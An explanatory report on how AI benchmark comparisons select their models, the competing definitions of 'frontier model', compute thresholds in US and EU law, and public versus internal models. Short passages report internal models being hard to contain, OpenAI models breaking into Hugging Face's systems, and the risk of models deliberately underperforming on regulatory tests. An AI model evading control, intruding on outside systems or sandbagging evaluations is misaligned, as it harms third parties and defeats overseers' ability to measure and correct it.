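# Which models are compared: inclusion rules, the meaning of "frontier" and selection effects in AI benchmarks

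## How AI models are compared, and where the choice of models enters

A comparison of AI models shows how several models performed on the same tests. Developers publish comparisons when they release a new model, research groups and companies maintain them on public websites, and government institutes produce them to judge what AI can do. People read them to pick a product or to see how fast AI is improving. Every comparison omits some models, and the conclusions a reader can draw depend on which models are included.

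An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer, and most current models learned to do this from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts wrote at governments' request, counts any organisation that designs, builds or adapts models as a developer. The term therefore covers both OpenAI and a university group that retrains someone else's model. Some developers sell access to a model but keep its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, private. Evaluators can test such a closed model only if the developer gives them access. Other developers publish the parameters, and anyone can then download, run and test the resulting open-weight model without asking.

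A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a model earns credit when its code passes a set of checks. A leaderboard is a published table that ranks models by their results on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes both kinds. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, every model answered the same questions in the same order. On LMArena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one and only then learns the models' names.

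Each row of such a table is an entry, meaning a particular version of a model with its settings and the software around it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, reports that changing the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and operates it step by step, shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who includes GPT-5 in a table therefore also has to choose a version, settings and scaffold.

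### Scores and ranks

A score is a model's result on a test. A rank is its position relative to the other models in the comparison set, meaning the models that a given evaluation tests and reports together. The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose five models take a coding test and a science test, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Coding | Science | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
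| Ash | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Birch | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| Cedar | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Elm | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Fir | 40 | 48 | 44 |
| Average of the set | 68 | 62 | 65 |

Now take Birch out, perhaps because its developer withdrew it from sale, and read the table again:

| Statement | All five models | Without Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's science score | 60 | 60 |
| First place overall | Birch, by 4 points | Ash, by 3 points |
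| First place in science | Birch, by 4 points | Cedar, by 14 points |
| First place in coding | Ash, by 10 points | Ash, by 20 points |
| Average science score of the set | 62 | 58 |

The four remaining models keep their own scores, but nearly everything likely to make a headline has changed. Ash's lead in coding has doubled, and Ash has gone from below average in science to above average. The order of the four stays the same because each model's overall figure depends only on its own two results, which is not true of every ranking method.

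Every statement in the right-hand column is true, including "Ash is the best of these four" and "Birch is the best of these five". Shortening the first to "Ash is the best model" is misleading because it leaves out which models were compared.

Ranks are also less certain than they look, even when the set of models stays fixed. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) recalculates rankings on many random resamples of the results to estimate how far a model's position could move by chance, given the limited number of tasks in a benchmark. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the plausible range for each of the two leading entries ran from first place to sixth, and 13 models shared the leading tier. Of the 14 benchmarks in the study, 12 had more than one model in their leading tier. A table that shows only the "top five" may well leave out models that the benchmark cannot distinguish from those it includes.

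### Four points at which someone chooses the models

An inclusion rule is the criterion by which a model enters or leaves a comparison set. Often nobody writes it down. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on India's AI models, defines its "global frontier models" as the four that ranked highest on two outside leaderboards in August 2026 and also had public technical reports. A model could therefore lead both leaderboards and still be excluded because it had no public technical report. A "frontier model" here means one at or near the leading edge at a given date, though definitions differ.

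People apply rules about which models to include, knowingly or not, when they build a benchmark, run it, publish the results and summarise them.

Test builders need to run models on their tasks to find out whether the tasks are useful. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of ten governments and government bodies that evaluate AI, warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard do not help to compare models. It tells evaluators of frontier models to watch for saturation, which occurs when a test no longer separates the high scorers. Whether a test is too easy or too hard depends on which models take it. A test on which two models both score 99 may still separate two weaker ones. Sayed and Schuldt recount that the maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard replaced its benchmarks when they became too easy. The models already on the board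 therefore helped to determine which tests later models would face.

Running a test costs money and requires access to the models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran its main set of benchmarks on six models: three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. That selection suits a study of how generations differ but would be a poor basis for a survey of the industry. Two further tests, which measured skill at cyberattacks, covered ten models and five models respectively. Both included Mythos Preview, a model checkpoint (a saved version) that Anthropic had provided to the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation. An evaluator without such an arrangement could not have included it, whatever its budget. Because the paper uses three different sets of models, a reader who applies a conclusion from one set to another is changing the models as well as the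 test.

At the publication stage, whoever runs a leaderboard decides which results to show. Arena lists only models that are generally available to the public, for example through open weights or a public API. The Stanford centre that maintains the HELM leaderboards picks models from major companies and research labs, while the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard accepts submissions from researchers. Sayed and Schuldt object that closed lists make it harder for small labs to win recognition. But a leaderboard that relies on open submission includes only models that their makers or supporters chose to enter.

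Together, these decisions leave very large gaps in the public record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, the collection has results for 49,865, or about 1.35%. Many of the missing pairs would make little sense, such as a small French chatbot and a test of Korean law. But for 98.2% of the pairs with results, only one party had reported a result, so readers can seldom check a figure against a second source.

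Summarising a record with missing results means dropping models, dropping benchmarks or estimating the missing results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested 192 models but used 169 for its analysis across benchmarks, because 23 lacked a result on at least one. Its list of models marks those 23. The loss can be much greater. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of AI conversation in European languages, compared its own ranking with four outside rankings on only five models, because it omitted those without published scores.

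The arithmetic shows how little five models can support. The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of models, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. The study found τ values of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 against the four outside rankings. If no models tie, these correspond to eight, seven, six and five pairs in the same order, so each value differs from the next by only one pair. The study presents the figures as descriptive.

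### The models in the table and the models a conclusion is about

Epidemiology has useful terms for this problem. The target population is the group researchers want to apply their conclusions to. Selection bias is a systematic error that arises when the observed cases differ from that group in ways that affect the result. *Studies of prevalence*, a paper on estimating how common a disease is, describes how this bias can arise both when researchers choose whom to invite and when only some of those invited take part. AI evaluation has rough counterparts to both steps, since evaluators choose which models to test and developers may then grant or withhold access.

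An estimate can be correct for a population even if the sample behind it does not mirror that population. *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases*, a study of a Norwegian cohort of parents and children, distinguishes between these two properties.

Suppose 100 models are on sale, 20 large and 80 small, and someone wants to know their average refusal rate for dangerous requests. Testing only the large models gives the right answer if size makes no difference to refusals. But if large models refuse 90% of the time and small ones 60%, the true average is 66% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60), and testing only the large models overstates it by 24 points. Reuel and colleagues say their own collection has a similar bias, with too many frontier-scale models and too many English-language benchmarks, because its sources do.

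Random sampling works poorly when the target is the most capable model in existence. A random sample of 20 models from a population of 100 will usually give a decent estimate of the average, but it has only a one in five chance of including the best model. A single model is enough if it is the best one. Any set of models gives a lower bound, because on a given test the best model in existence scores at least as high as the best model in the set. The set can't be used to determine how much higher it might score. Epoch AI reports only on models it can run, so it has no data from its own tests for models that developers use only internally. Its results therefore describe the public frontier, the most capable models that outsiders can use.

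### Which set suits which question

NAAIMES puts the purpose of an evaluation first because it "shapes every decision that follows". Readers of evaluations have different purposes. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of the results.

A buyer needs a comparison of models they can buy, afford and run on their own hardware. If Birch is not available in their country, the four-model table above is the right one for them. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) takes this approach. It compares a modest Italian model with popular models of suitable size, and adds one closed commercial model, GPT-5 nano, to indicate the gap. Such a comparison is still useful to the buyer without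 the largest models, but it would be much less useful if it left out an obvious rival of the same size and price.

For a regulator who wants to know the most that AI can do, testing weak models adds nothing, and leaving out one strong model can reverse the finding. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the Mythos Preview checkpoint it used was the first model to solve both of the UK institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, from start to finish. Without it, the institute would have concluded at that date that no model it had tested could do this. Regulators and academics tend to choose open-weight models for convenience, since anyone can test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, which is roughly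 the likely error from relying on them.

Which systems to test also depends on the question being asked. Epoch AI holds that one standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models with each other, but that measuring the limit of what AI can do calls for testing the leading products, each with its own software.

A researcher who asks how models typically behave has to specify whether they mean the typical model or the model behind a typical conversation, because the two may be very different. Sayed and Schuldt list the ten language models with the most downloads at the end of September 2025 on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, came first with 11.6 million downloads, and eight of the ten had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Downloads are a crude measure of use, and the list cannot include closed models. Even so, hardly any of these ten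 would be included in a comparison of frontier models.

A researcher may also choose models for variety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses open and closed models, with known sizes from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, because it studies the behaviour of 56 benchmarks, and a benchmark's results reveal little about it if every model gets the same score. Epoch AI's collection serves several purposes. It gives priority to leading releases, then adds the best open-weight models, the best models from outside the United States, and models with an estimate of the computing power used in training, so that users can study how performance varies with openness, country and computing power. Users have to select the right rows for each question, because an average over the whole collection would describe neither the market nor the frontier.

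## What "frontier" means

Many evaluations describe the models they tested as "frontier models", and the phrase serves as their inclusion rule, although people use it in at least five senses. It can mean models that score highest at a given date, took a great deal of computing power to train, could do serious harm, come from large companies, or perform well for their price. A large company's newest flagship usually fits all five senses. The models just below it fit some senses but not others, and these are the models an evaluator has to decide about.

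### Five senses of the word

In everyday use the word refers to relative capability. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as "the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time". Sexton listed seven of them in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, but gave no rule for telling the seventh from the eighth. Anyone who wants to apply the definition has to add a test, a date and a margin d:

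a model is a frontier model if its score ≥ (the best score at that date) − d

With d = 0 only the leader qualifies. With a margin of 30 points on a 100-point test, half the market might.

Official definitions of this kind differ by a word or two. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes "high-impact capabilities" in EU law as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, so the leading model and its equals both qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety, used the phrase "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only future models, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced ones.

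One definition counts a model as frontier if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a fixed threshold, usually 10^25 or 10^26. In its work on training compute, Epoch AI has instead used a top-N rule, which counts a model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. With a fixed threshold, more models qualify as computing gets cheaper. With a top-ten rule, the compute needed to qualify rises as developers train larger models, but a model that once qualified keeps the label.

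Policy papers in 2023 often tied "frontier" to danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied the word to highly capable general models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made a similar idea into a legal test (reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*). The order covered models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters that showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model still counted if the version on sale had safeguards. President Trump revoked the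 order in January 2025.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) starts from the developer instead of the model. It proposes regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, and counts five to ten such firms in the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the properties of any single model are a poor guide to a system's abilities, which increasingly come from the software around the model, from several models working together and from the computing power used while answering. This approach may well be right for a regulator, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose which models to test, because it covers everything a large company makes.

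Engineers also use "frontier" as economists do, to mean the best available trade-offs. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting cost along with accuracy and plotting the two together. A model is on this frontier if no other model scores at least as high for the same price or less, leaving aside exact ties. A tiny model that scores 30 out of 100 can be on it if every other model that scores 30 or higher costs more.

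### The legal thresholds in December 2026

The legal definitions matter to readers of benchmarks because a model can qualify as a "frontier model" in law yet rank low in every table, or rank high without qualifying. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found broad agreement on what developers should do but much less on which models and developers should be covered.

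Three US states define "frontier model" in nearly the same way. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines it as a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ..." (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data and suited to many different tasks. The count includes computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

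Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new frontier model they deploy. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. A start-up that lightly retrains another company's giant model does not seem to become a frontier developer, because the threshold applies to the computing power the start-up itself has used or intends to use.

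New York's RAISE Act originally had a wider and more complicated definition, which also required training to have cost at least $100 million and covered models distilled from larger ones, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at accredited universities. The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

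Illinois followed with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, says the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of this kind. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two thresholds as the other states' laws and starts the audits in 2028. According to Maldonado, the definition in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also matches California's.

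The EU's nearest equivalent is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs to this category if it has high-impact capabilities, in the relative sense described above. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (version of 27 July 2026), the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

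The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider. The provider can use benchmark results as evidence but not safeguards, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing.

The threshold of 10^26 operations therefore determines whether a foundation model is a frontier model in the three states, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 only shifts the burden of proof. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

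### Six hard cases

All the models in this table are invented. The first row shows the best model on sale, for comparison. The score is out of 100 on a broad test, and the last column gives the developer's yearly spending on AI.

| Model | Score | Training operations | Price per task | Dangerous skill | Developer's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current flagship | 90 | 5 × 10^26 | $4.00 | Hacking | $20 billion |
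| Small distilled model | 81 | 2 × 10^24 | $0.20 | Hacking | $20 billion |
| Last year's flagship | 76 | 2 × 10^26 | $3.00 | Hacking | $20 billion |
| Best open-weight model | 84 | 6 × 10^25 | $1.00 | Hacking | $300 million |
| Specialised biology model | 15 | 1 × 10^24 | $0.50 | Biology | $20 million |
| Costly run, poor result | 60 | 3 × 10^26 | $5.00 | None | $5 billion |
| Never released | 97 | 1 × 10^27 | None | Hacking | $20 billion |

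Definite answers require a few more assumptions. The relative definition includes models within 10 points of the best model on sale, and the developer test has a threshold of $1 billion. The distilled model has 8 billion parameters and learned from the current flagship. Last year's flagship and the costly run were among the ten largest models at their release, but the open-weight model was not. The danger test is the general one from Executive Order 14110.

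| Definition | Small distilled | Last year's flagship | Best open-weight | Specialised | Costly, poor | Never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the best on sale | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US state laws (10^26) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act (10^25) | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless rebutted | Depends on its use |
| Ten largest at release | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
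| Potential for danger | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Developer's size | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best score for its price | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers much of the skill for a small share of the computing power. The distilled model scores higher than last year's flagship with a hundredth of the operations, yet the state laws cover only the flagship. The EU may cover both. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the count for a distilled model includes the computing power that went into the original. The post discusses this for a lower threshold, which decides whether a model is general-purpose. If the same count applies at the 10^25 threshold, the distilled model's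 total includes the flagship's 5 × 10^26 and is well over the limit.

Oddly, the danger test excludes it because its 8 billion parameters are fewer than "tens of billions". Ball and Ramakrishnan give a similar real example, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024. It did better than many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

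Last year's flagship model still meets any fixed compute threshold it met at release. It also still meets a definition based on dangerous capabilities, because a rival's better model doesn't reduce its ability to help hackers. It stops counting as frontier only under definitions that compare it with today's models. According to the European Commission, EU law compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the duties attached to a model may not end just because newer models overtake it.

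The best open-weight model performs nearly as well as the flagship, and anyone can retrain it for a harmful purpose. In this example, it falls outside all three state laws because its training compute is too low, and even with more compute, its developer would be too small for the stricter duties to apply. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, as reproduced in AGORA, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further legislation. The EU rules do cover the model, because they don't exempt models with published parameters if those models count as posing systemic risk.

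None of the seven definitions includes the specialised biology model, although it has a capability that greatly worries governments. They exclude it because it is narrow or small, or because its developer is small. The executive order had a separate interim rule that would have covered it, with a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. An evaluator interested in biological risk who tests only models that meet one of the seven definitions of "frontier" will miss it.

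A model that was expensive to train but performs poorly is a frontier model by every measure of inputs, but people who want to know what AI can do would have no reason to test it. Its provider would have the best chance of rebutting the EU presumption, because it could submit the model's low benchmark scores as evidence.

The unreleased model has no price or release date, so two of the definitions don't cover it. Its status under the state laws is clear, because a developer's duties begin when training begins.

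### Fixed lines and moving ones

A developer plans and pays for a training run in advance, so it can usually estimate whether the run will cross a fixed compute threshold and prepare for its legal duties. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that training compute is easy to quantify, monitor and verify, which helps both the developer and the enforcer. California's law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law applies, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

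Relative definitions do badly on the first of these criteria. A developer cannot know whether its model will be within 10 points of the best next spring, because that depends on what rivals release.

Critics of fixed thresholds reply that computing power is harder to count than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used to generate synthetic training data, in a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point, or on a new training technique that brought no improvement. They also ask how to treat a model that goes on learning after release. Regulators can answer such questions. For example, the trade news site PPC Land reports in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* that the EU has decided to count synthetic data. But if each state answered differently, the same model might be over the threshold in one state and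 under it in another, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below it.

The deeper objection is that the threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine-learning literature suggesting that danger jumps at 10^26 operations. Supporters had mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. OpenAI's o1 later showed that a model could improve greatly by using more compute on each answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

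Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be one sixty-fourth the size of the largest run in three years. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the executive order introduced that figure in 2023, and that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado also cites Epoch AI's projections that about 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At least 30 models had already passed the lower EU threshold by June 2025, according to Sexton. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold can also miss capable new models while still including older, larger ones.

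Relative definitions are meant to solve this problem, and they keep the category small. Maldonado and Sexton both want a capability-based definition that is updated as technology advances. Besides creating uncertainty for developers, a relative definition drops a dangerous model from the category once enough rivals overtake it, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Applying the definition also requires knowing how capable the best models are, which the companies that have them may not want to disclose.

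Whether to measure compute or capability is a separate choice from whether the threshold should change over time, though this debate tends to merge the two. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that year, kept them separate. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test measured capability against a fixed 2024 level, so it would have covered models that reached that level with less compute. But every ordinary model would eventually have exceeded that level. The final version replaced the test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded models as computing became cheaper.

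The EU combines a moving definition with a fixed presumption, and its experience suggests that such a scheme stays current only if someone updates the threshold. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold by itself, but in April 2026 it still had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the July 2026 text still has 10^25.

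For most comparisons of capability, a relative rule with a stated test, date and margin works better than a fixed threshold. The strongest argument for a fixed threshold in legislation is that it gives developers advance notice. That matters much less for a benchmark, because no developer needs two years' notice that its model will appear in a table. The relative rule's margin will be somewhat arbitrary, but readers can see it and choose another.

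### The public frontier and the internal one

A relative definition of "frontier" depends on the best model, and outsiders may not know which model that is. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios also reported that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest of them.

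OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. Because that model was internal-only, no public leaderboard could have included it.

There are several degrees of access between public and internal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS also reports that on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US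 citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. For a time, an evaluator's nationality therefore partly determined which models they could use.

Even careful authors switch between these levels without saying so. Sexton's memo notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because these were so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Yet its list of seven frontier models includes Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic and omits Mythos. That omission is hard to justify under the memo's definition of frontier models as the "most advanced and capable", but it makes sense if the list is meant to cover the public frontier.

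The claim that a benchmark "covers frontier models" may mean that its results table includes all the leading models on sale at a given date. That can be true, and readers can check it. But if the claim means that the table shows the limit of what AI can do, stronger internal models may make it false, and the evaluator has no way to find out.

An unreleased model could disprove the claim "frontier models cannot solve this task", so it should read "none of the models we tested solved it", with the names and the date. The claim "frontier models can solve this task" is much safer, because it needs only one success and a better unreleased model would not make it false.

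Which models count as close to the frontier also depends on whether internal models are included. In the invented example, the best model on sale scored 90, so the bar was 80, and three public models cleared it: the flagship, the open-weight model and the distilled one. The internal model scores 97. If it counts, the bar rises to 87 and only the flagship clears it, even though the other two models haven't changed. People outside the company would still call those two frontier models, while people inside might reasonably consider them a generation behind.

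Regulation can cover in-house models that benchmarks miss. California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so they will not help anyone compile a leaderboard. The position in Europe is less clear. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume their in-house models fall outside the Act. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that a company uses purely for research.

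### When a benchmark defines its own frontier

A benchmark's makers often choose "frontier models" to test and then report what "frontier models" can do. This is harmless if the label has a meaning apart from the results. It becomes circular if the results, or the choice of models itself, supply the meaning. Six more invented models show the difference. Each has a score on an established outside index and a score on a new test:

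| Model | Outside index | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 92 | 40 |
| Juniper | 90 | 55 |
| Larch | 88 | 35 |
| Maple | 80 | 60 |
| Oak | 75 | 58 |
| Pine | 60 | 20 |

If the frontier means the top three models on the outside index (Hazel, Juniper and Larch), their average on the new test is 43, slightly below the average of 45 for all six models. This finding is interesting because it could have come out differently. It suggests that the new test measures something the index does not.

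Now suppose "frontier" means the three models with the highest scores on the new test, which are Maple, Oak and Juniper. They average 58, and the other three average 32. The evaluator can correctly report that frontier models lead by 26 points, but this lead is guaranteed because the top three scorers on any test will beat the rest on that test. The headline also changes from "frontier models fail most of the test" to "frontier models pass more than half of it", even though the models' answers are the same.

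A less obvious version arises when "frontier models" means "the models we tested". An evaluator tests five well-known models, finds that all of them fail, and writes that the task is beyond frontier models. Someone then shows that a sixth model can do it. If the evaluator replies that the sixth was not a frontier model, no result could have refuted the claim. Publishing the inclusion rule before running the test prevents this, because the rule then determines whether the sixth model should have been included.

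Taking the label from an outside source avoids both problems but can carry over that source's omissions. The paper on Indian models described earlier took its "global frontier models" from two outside leaderboards, so its own results could not affect which models counted as frontier. However, any model missing from those leaderboards was also missing from its frontier group. If each new benchmark reuses an earlier benchmark's list of frontier models, a strong model from an unfamiliar developer may be left out of all of them because it was absent from the first.

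The EU faces a similar circularity in law, since it has to identify the most advanced models to decide which models match them. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a way to do this with benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and the coding test HumanEval. They combine a model's scores into one capability measure and compare it with a threshold derived from a reference model. The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that varies most across a group of models, so they depend on which models are in the group. If the group contained only near-identical flagships that all scored 95 on a benchmark, that benchmark would get little weight, even if it sharply separated them from every other model on the market.

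The proposal avoids this circularity by having the enforcement authority choose the reference model, on legal, policy and risk grounds as well as scientific ones. Experts oversee the choice of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months and taking precautions against companies that deliberately do badly on the tests, since a developer could avoid the extra duties if its model falls short of the reference. Developers who want to appear on a leaderboard have the opposite incentive, so the same model might have one set of scores for customers and a lower set for the regulator.

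## How evaluators and developers choose the models they compare

Some inclusion rules are specific enough that an outsider could apply them and get nearly the same list of models as the evaluator. Others only set priorities, so the list depends on how many staff the evaluator has, what a test costs and which developers grant access. When a developer launches a model, it chooses which rivals to compare it with.

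### Epoch AI's "notable" models

Besides its benchmark results, Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, which held 3,545 of them on 13 June 2026. A model can enter if reliable documents show that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, if it learns from data, and if someone has actually trained it. Epoch AI then marks a model as "notable" if it meets any one of six criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
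- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

A benchmark is "recognised" if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence, and they counted the weather model GraphCast as the best of its time because of comparisons on a weather database that is not a benchmark. They may also mark a model as notable if it is unusually cheap for its performance. *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper that trained small models to study how performance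 grows with size, met none of the criteria.

People sometimes count notable models by country to judge who is ahead in AI, and the rule affects those counts in ways that are easy to miss. The cost criterion is a good example, because its threshold moves:

threshold = the greater of $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far

Suppose country A trains 5 models a year at $50 million each, country B trains 20 at $3 million each, and none of the models meets any other inclusion criterion. If the most expensive model so far cost $80 million, the cost threshold is $1 million and B leads 20 to 5. Then someone trains a model for $500 million, which raises the threshold to $5 million. If both countries repeat this the following year, with the same number of models at the same cost, A leads 5 to 0.

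Epoch AI also prefers to include only the version of a model family that used the most computing power, unless another version is notable in its own right. A company that releases one model in ten sizes may therefore get a single entry, the same as a company that releases one model in one size.

Epoch AI's staff find models through news coverage, releases from the main AI labs, benchmarks, leading conferences and the bibliographies of notable papers. They usually add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. An early count for any year will therefore be too low for countries whose developers get little attention from these sources. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for audio, so a country that specialised in speech would look weaker than it is.

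The criteria are not unreasonable, since a database of important models needs some test of importance, and Epoch AI publishes the test it uses. But if one country has three times as many notable models as another, it has not necessarily built three times as many good models.

### What METR measures, and when

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, has no numerical rule for choosing models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". METR tries to evaluate notable releases but doesn't promise to cover them all. It tends to prioritise evaluations that people use to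 assess risks from AI acting autonomously, and it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

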